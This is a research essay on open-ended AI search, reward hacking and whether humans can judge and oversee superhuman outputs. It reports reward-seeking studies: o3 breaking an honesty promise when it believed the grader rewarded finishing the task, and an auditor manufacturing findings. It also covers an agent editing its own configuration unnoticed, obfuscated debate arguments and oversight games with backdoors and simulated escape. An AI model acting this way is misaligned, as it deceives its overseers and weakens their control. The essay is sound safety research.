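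Novelty search makes this worse because it rewards artifacts for differing from those in the archive. If the judge was trained on people's judgements of artifacts like those in the archive, then the more novel an artifact is, the less relevant that training data is to it. A language model used to judge interestingness has a much broader base because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing. That should postpone the problem, but a search that keeps producing new kinds of artifacts will eventually produce some that nobody has written about.

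### Systems that learn what their judge rewards

So far, the exploitation has been accidental, because static that a neural network classifies as a lion cannot intend to fool it. Gao and colleagues considered whether a system might manipulate its reward model on purpose, but thought the models they used were not capable enough to do so. They warned that their formulas might stop working once models became capable enough.

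A more recent experiment looked for an early form of this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. A model that seeks reward looks the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

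The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

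| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. Højmark and colleagues also found that, on average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. All these versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't show how OpenAI's released model behaves.

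The effect may also be specific to certain models or training methods. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, so it is fairly weak evidence, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

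*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking could start very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the environments were diverse enough. Researchers could test the hypothesis with the framework for measuring training pressures that Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo Research published in December 2026, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

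Variety might have this effect because it limits how often a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward. Suppose a system succeeds at tasks 1,000 times during training. If those successes are spread evenly over ten environments, such a trick can earn reward up to 100 times. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it can earn reward only once. But working out what the grader wants and doing it could earn reward 1,000 times in either case.

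Environment generators such as POET and OMNI-EPIC are designed to make training more varied, so the hypothesis applies directly to them if the system they train can reason about a grader. POET's walker can't, because its network is too small. Variety also favours good general strategies, such as understanding the task and doing it properly. Reward-seeking becomes a danger when it is easier to learn than these strategies or gets more reward, as it would whenever the grader makes mistakes.

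Training against the resulting misbehaviour may not remove it. Højmark and colleagues point out that such training might only update the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and leave it just as inclined to seek reward. They cite inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it has less reason to treat earning reward as defying them.

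### Limits on change, ensembles and fresh judgements

The simplest way to protect a reward model from overoptimisation is to limit how far the system may move from its starting point, usually with a penalty on divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For any given divergence, true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is sensible for a chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose of an open-ended search.

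A search can also push less hard in each round. If a judge only rejects the worse half of the candidates and the search chooses at random among the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The search would then take longer to find both its best artifacts and the judge's worst errors. OMNI works somewhat like this, because its language model sorts tasks into interesting and boring and doesn't pick out the most interesting one.

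Another approach is to score cautiously when the judge is uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating uncertainty, often with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary program scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. The strange program has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.0, but if the search uses each program's lowest score, the ordinary program ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.2.

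Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which Aouad and colleagues cite. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, in which case they will agree and the ensemble won't register any uncertainty.

Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Banghua Zhu and others that a system trained on a cautious reward model can succeed where one trained on an ordinary reward model fails. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the relevant outputs well enough, and a search for novelty keeps producing outputs they don't cover. A cautious reward model also gives low scores to whatever it is unsure about, which will include most new ideas. A team could send the uncertain cases to people instead of rejecting them, although an open-ended search might produce a great many.

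Having a judge compare outputs instead of scoring each one alone can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded each investigation by itself, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. The reward became harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The trained auditor matched a much larger model on their overall measure. Paired comparisons are harder to arrange in an open-ended search, where two artifacts may be attempts at completely different things.

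The remedy best suited to open-ended search is to keep collecting human judgements of new artifacts and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues analysed this for reinforcement learning. If developers split the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, true reward increases by

b · d · log k

The benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of stages, so going from one stage to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. New reward models also don't reduce the losses that random noise causes.

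But the calculation is more encouraging if the stages stay the same length as the search goes on. In the invented example, one round of best-of-16 with a fresh reward model raises true reward by 0.99. If every round had a fresh reward model and the gains added up, ten rounds would bring true reward to 9.9, whereas using a single reward model throughout would bring it to 0.61. Refreshing the reward model only once, after the fifth round, would give 2.4.

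The available tests support updating the judge, though none involves a long open-ended search with human judges. Updating worked for Christiano and colleagues' agents and, with simulated judgements, for Ding and colleagues' robot arm. *RLAnything* (2026) updated the reward model and the training environments alongside the system. Each update improved performance, including on tasks unlike those in training. All the tasks involved computer use or household activities, where software can usually check whether the system has succeeded.

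New judgements can take a long time to collect. Reward models in the 2022 experiments learned very little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. If each new reward model needed that many, people could supply them in a few hours by comparing short video clips. Comparing programs could plausibly take five minutes each time, or about a month of full-time work in total. A team could reduce this work by reusing older judgements and asking people only about artifacts for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

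The promising figure of 9.9 also depends on a and b staying the same from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues make this assumption in their analysis and say it needs testing. For it to hold, people must be able to judge the tenth round's artifacts as reliably as the first round's.

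## Whether people can understand and judge what the system makes

Fresh judgements protect a search only while people can still judge what it produces. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness gives a reason to hope that they can, because a system that people can no longer learn from doesn't count as open-ended for those people. Anyone who wants an open-ended system would then have to help people keep up with it, even if they didn't care about safety.

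### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that produces artifacts one after another and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer's loss is a number that gets larger as a prediction gets worse. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss on artifact T when the observer has seen only the first t artifacts, and E for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

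- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, the system would always go on to produce artifacts that were harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the system's history makes any later artifact easier to predict.

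A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to what happened. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing its move 37 at 1 in 10,000. An observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a person would have had a loss of 9.2 on that move. If studying AlphaGo's games led them to give such a move a 5% chance, the loss would fall to 3.0.

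A television showing random static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns what static is like and then has nothing left to learn. If the television keeps switching at random between unrelated channels, there is always something new, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn the principles, or for an alien who already knows them all.

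The observer also decides which features count. A research student reading another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and try to learn from the methods. In the definition, the choice of loss represents what the observer finds interesting.

### Does open-endedness require human understanding?

Hughes and colleagues expect artifacts to become harder to understand as they get more complex. They conclude from the learnability condition that any open-ended system worth building must be able to "bring human observers along with it".

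This gives builders a target but no means of reaching it. A system can keep running after people stop being able to understand what it makes. It would no longer count as open-ended for people, but its artifacts may still be powerful, profitable or dangerous. A company that wants better computer chips might not care whether anybody learns from the designs, as long as the chips work.

The definition also allows non-human observers. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman AI with a better memory could still judge itself open-ended after people no longer did, so they say human observers must take priority for safety. That rule is sensible, but it adds to the definition. They also suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system to guide it towards artifacts that people would find novel and learnable, and OMNI's language model does something similar. But a proxy can keep learning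 after people have stopped, so its success wouldn't show that people were keeping up.

Another problem is that the definition sets no minimum speed for the observer's learning. Suppose one observer's loss is T − t and another's is T − t/1,000. Both losses rise with T and fall with t, so the system is open-ended for both observers. The table gives their losses on three artifacts after they have seen all the earlier ones.

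| Artifact | Loss of the fast learner | Loss of the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 9.991 |
| 100th | 1 | 99.901 |
| 1,000th | 1 | 999.001 |

A fast learner keeps up with the system, while a slow learner falls further behind with every artifact but still learns a tiny amount from each. A system can therefore outpace people and remain open-ended for them. The argument from learnability rules out only the case where people stop learning.

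In another way the condition is too strict, because it requires every addition to the history to help. Hughes and colleagues describe a reader of increasingly complex Wikipedia articles who forgets what a derivative is and then finds the article on the chain rule harder to follow. They suggest a weaker version in which the loss nearly always falls. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. For example, AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, shows people little that is new after about a month of training.

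Still, the definition could be useful for measurement. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers can test whether a system is open-ended to people by measuring how well people predict it. A team could show reviewers the run so far, ask them to predict features of the next artifacts, and slow the search if their predictions got worse. This test would show whether the reviewers were in the slow learner's position.

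### Predicting an artifact is not the same as evaluating it

Reviewers could pass such a test and still miss something harmful. Suppose 1% of the programs a search produces secretly leak users' data, and the observer's loss measures only errors in predicting visible features such as a program's purpose, length and speed. After 10,000 programs, the loss might have fallen at every step and the observer might predict these features very well, yet it might not have detected any of the roughly 100 programs that leak data.

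Including leaks in the loss wouldn't solve this by itself, because an observer who predicted "no leak" every time would be right 99% of the time. Somebody would have to look for leaks and know how to recognise one.

Sheth and colleagues also point out that later artifacts can be novel and learnable without staying aligned with human values, so they measure risk separately. They define an artifact's risk as the harm the observer expects from it, given the artifacts seen so far, and call the artifact acceptably safe if this risk is below a chosen threshold. But an observer may expect little harm because the artifact is harmless or because they know too little to worry, and the measure can't distinguish these cases.

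Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". They cite work on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A person could have learned a great deal from such a program's ordinary games without suspecting this weakness.

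### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

The best evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system also comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move lost three points and scored 97 out of 100.

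The quality of human play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences from past games. Before the programs arrived, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier ones scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

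Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The players had apparently learned something more general. The improvement remained after the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, which makes memorising the right replies practically impossible. Players also responded better after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line.

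A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes of improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that the average gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

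People are still far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. AlphaGo Zero, another self-taught successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a difference of 1,285 points, the standard formula gives the human an expected score of

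1 / (1 + 10^(1,285/400)) ≈ 0.0006

or about one win in 1,600 games. This is only a rough guide, because a program's rating at that level comes from games against other programs. But professional players seem to be in the slow learner's position: they have learned from the programs without catching up.

Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues as evidence that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo, but that study scored only moves in games between people. It supports the claim that people learned, but not that they became harder for AlphaGo to beat.

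### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players learned mostly by studying what the programs did. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract particular ideas from AlphaZero's neural network and teach them to chess players:

1. They found positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to others it had considered. They then looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.
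2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

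Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation of the concepts in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
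| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty and that the grandmasters may have partly learned to look for unusual moves in general.

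In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance let AlphaZero later give up its queen and come out ahead, a plan that would lose otherwise. A chess player can follow this once somebody shows them, even though one of the world's best players had missed it.

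Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words and warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. Although a player can benefit from an idea without being able to state it, somebody overseeing an AI system may need to state it, for example to explain to colleagues why a design is unsafe or to write a rule against similar designs.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether people could understand the 97.6% of concepts that the teaching stage removed. Some may have been too hard for people to understand, but that stage also required an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one, so a concept could have been removed for other reasons. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the researchers had chosen for being easy to teach, and harmful artifacts might not be teachable.

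Games also make it unusually easy for people to learn from a machine, because the rules stay the same and the result eventually shows whose strategy was better. Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from AlphaGo largely because people invented Go. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games "a rare example" of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

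### A counterexample that is easier to check than to explain

One example from outside games comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. It says that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that disproves this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), a computer-checked proof dated the same day, reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

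The map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point whose three coordinates are

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can do school algebra can check that the map isn't reversible. It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the result which point it started from. For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining step is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which shows whether the map is reversible close to each point. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and any nonzero constant is enough.

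Understanding why such a map exists is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted the next day on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says the formula at first looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant is constant only if about 1,300 coefficients cancel out, but a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

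Mathematicians had already found a partial explanation. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. It isn't reversible because a typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. The construction also requires a certain set of these pairs to have the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses a different approach to explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

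The episode supports the hope that people can learn from AI discoveries, since people understood much of this result within about a day. But it was a single result that fitted on three lines and had the attention of leading mathematicians. If a search produced thousands of such results a day, most would go unexplained, although people could still check them.

### Judging an artifact by what it does

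People can sometimes judge an artifact that they don't understand at all. For example, Clune described a network that generated alien-looking images to train a second network. Researchers could tell that the images worked without interpreting them, because they could measure how well the second network read real handwriting.

A test like this finds only the effects that somebody measures. Suppose the images also taught the second network to misread any digit with a small dot in the corner. If none of the test images had such a dot, the network would get the same score with or without the fault. Accuracy on ordinary handwriting is most of what people want from a digit reader, but they want much more from an agent that can send emails or run programs than a high score on its main task.

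Clune mentions that designers could instead make the artifacts themselves easier to understand by restricting the system to environments in a simulator that follows our laws of physics. This would make the search easier and the resulting skills more relevant to our world and "more comprehensible to us". But it would exclude some of the strange but useful artifacts that make such a generator attractive.

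People can't judge what a system makes if they don't look at it, even when it would be easy to understand. Sheth and colleagues describe a report of an agent, built with OpenClaw, that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

### Research that experts rejected

Much of what an AI research system produces cannot be tested quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked each paper's authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, further credit for computing, and internet access. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8.

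The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, criticising conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unprincipled choices of data. The agents had proposed promising ideas, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

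The reviewers were confident, rating their certainty 4 and 5 out of 5. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so the test wasn't neutral. Two papers are also weak evidence of how good AI-written research is in general. But the test shows that suitable experts could recognise bad AI-written research in 2026.

Those experts had already spent months answering the same questions, an advantage that people overseeing an open-ended search usually won't have. Even with that preparation, Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes days, which is why they could study only two papers. The experiment also didn't test whether experts can find a subtle mistake in an excellent paper, which is harder than recognising a clearly bad one.

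Reviewers without such close knowledge are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran in 2014 and 2021. In each, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. If a search used reviews like these to decide which research to build on, chance would strongly influence its direction.

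People can also struggle to understand why an agent did something, even with a full record of its work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary of the same experiments, Kapoor and Narayanan say the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs but still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early ideas and couldn't make good use of feedback. To fix the problem, a developer would need to know which explanation was right.

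Training a system on human approval may make its mistakes harder to catch, even if the system does not learn to mislead its evaluators. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers, and people catch 80 and accept 20. If training removes 72 of the 80 that people catch and none of the 20 they accept, 28 wrong answers remain. People still accept 20 of those, so the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 20% to 71%, although the system makes far fewer mistakes.

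### Which outputs people can still judge

People can easily judge some results that are far beyond what they could have produced. Their ability to judge a result depends more on whether a test that takes little effort covers what they care about.

| Output | How people can judge it in 2026 | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical counterexample | By calculation or a machine-checked proof | Why it works |
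| A strategy for a game | By playing many games | Weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't exploit |
| Training data or a faster algorithm | By measuring the result | Effects that nobody tests for |
| Research on a question that experts have already studied closely | By days of expert review | Subtle mistakes in otherwise good work |
| Research on a question that nobody has answered | By peer review, with inconsistent results | Whether the conclusion is right or the direction worthwhile |
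| An agent's motives | Not reliably, because agents with different motives can behave alike | Behaviour that appears only when nobody is watching |

People could therefore still judge the results of a search that produces only mathematical counterexamples, even if it went far beyond human ability. An automated AI researcher, such as the one Recursive is building, would produce several kinds of output. People can measure whether a new training method is faster, and Kapoor and Narayanan report rapid progress on improvements of this kind. Decisions about which research direction to pursue and whether a new agent is safe to build on are much harder to test, and they have the most influence on what the system makes next.

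## Using AI to help people evaluate

A system that can produce research too difficult for people to check may also be able to help them check it. Researchers call methods based on this idea scalable oversight. These methods include showing people AI-written critiques, having two models debate, splitting a task into parts that people can check, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor.

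### Critiques and debates

The simplest method adds an AI-written critique to an ordinary review. One model produces an answer, another writes a critique of its flaws, and a person reads both before deciding. The person then only has to confirm the flaws, which can be much faster than finding them. For example, a reviewer might need an hour to find a bug in a program but only a minute to try an input that, according to the critique, will crash it. This method assumes that critics can find flaws at least as well as the system can hide them, and that people can tell real flaws from invented ones.

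*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 work also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether AI critiques keep helping people depends on whether models' ability to criticise grows faster than their ability to write answers that are hard to criticise.

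Help from AI can also make people's judgement worse, for instance if they rely on it too much. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Debate lets each side answer the other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018:

1. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question.
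2. They criticise each other's arguments for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

Debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth should be a model's best strategy for winning. But a dishonest debater might hide its mistake in an argument too complicated for the judge to follow. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and in 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a form of debate intended to reduce it.

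Experiments before 2025 usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and had mixed results. Debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there. Some of the earlier benefit had apparently come from showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than from helping them reason about evidence they had.

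### Splitting a task into parts

People can also divide a large task until each part is small enough for a person to check, then combine the results. If a part is still too hard, they can ask an AI assistant for help. This assumes that people can judge the parts separately and that the combined result will be good if each part is.

Both assumptions are reasonable when someone has already identified the parts. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for courts deciding cases in which the defendant never responded, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. It checks a case against each legal requirement and cites the relevant documents so that a reviewer can look them up. In a controlled study with 66 law students, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching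 many documents.

But work can be wrong as a whole even when every part is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks at models that solve science problems by shortcuts. For example, a model might find the answer by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible numbers, without doing any of the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step is correct, so a person checking the steps would approve them all. In the paper's tests, only about 42% of the solutions that an automatic step checker flagged as shortcuts had used one.

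Small chances of error also add up. If an argument has 100 parts, and each part that passes review has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

The fourth method doesn't require anyone to judge the strong system's best work. Collin Burns and others introduced it in 2023 as weak-to-strong generalisation, using a small model in place of human supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure:

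1. Train a small model on correct answers, so that it can act as the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to show how well it could have done.

Burns and others measured success as the fraction of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

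If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on its labels is right 70% of the time, and the same strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, then training on the weak supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model.

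A strong model trained to copy a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model if it already learned most of what it needs in earlier training, so that the labels mainly show it which task to do. The weak model's mistakes must also be hard to imitate, because the strong model can learn them too if they follow a simple pattern.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. More labels may not help, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments in which training on too many labels eventually eliminated the gain. If people consistently mistake confident writing for good research, a strong model trained on enough of their judgements will probably learn to make the same mistake.

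### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They compared the models' skill at each game with their general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

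| Game | The overseer's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides, but the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after reading a debate | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | Both sides, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
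| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer | 9.4% |

The ratings work like those for Go players, so a player with a 400-point advantage wins a direct contest about ten times out of eleven. Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In all four games, the success rate falls further as the rating gap widens.

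These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether the extra steps help depends on whether the overseer or the model it oversees has the advantage when both are equally capable.

Suppose the overseer has a 500-point advantage in a game at equal general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side, and the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. The formulas from Engels and colleagues then give:

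| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |

Five steps would be best. Without the 500-point advantage, a single step would succeed about 0.3% of the time, and adding steps would lower that rate. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

The experiments simplify the problem in ways that could make oversight look easier or harder than it is. The attackers were prompted to misbehave. Their backdoors were often obvious to people, while real attacks may involve several files. The games also used only AI overseers, so they don't show how well people would do.

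### What human judges gain from debate

Two recent studies tested AI debate with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a study in which judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement in three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

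| Subject and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy, mainstream judges only | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate followed by weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped people correct mistaken beliefs, and consultancy didn't. But Carro and colleagues gave their judges only two options, so guessing would have been right half the time. After a debate between two copies of a very capable model, people were right less than 58% of the time. A search that built on every artifact such judges approved would still build on many bad ones.

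Human judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A team could therefore act on the confident judgements and check the others more carefully. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, also helped, but having the judges discuss the question after the debate did not.

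AI judges did not benefit as reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues may help explain the difference. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems with answers that software could check. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it.

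Debate helped in three of the five pairs, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a team could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, which would save reviewers a lot of reading.

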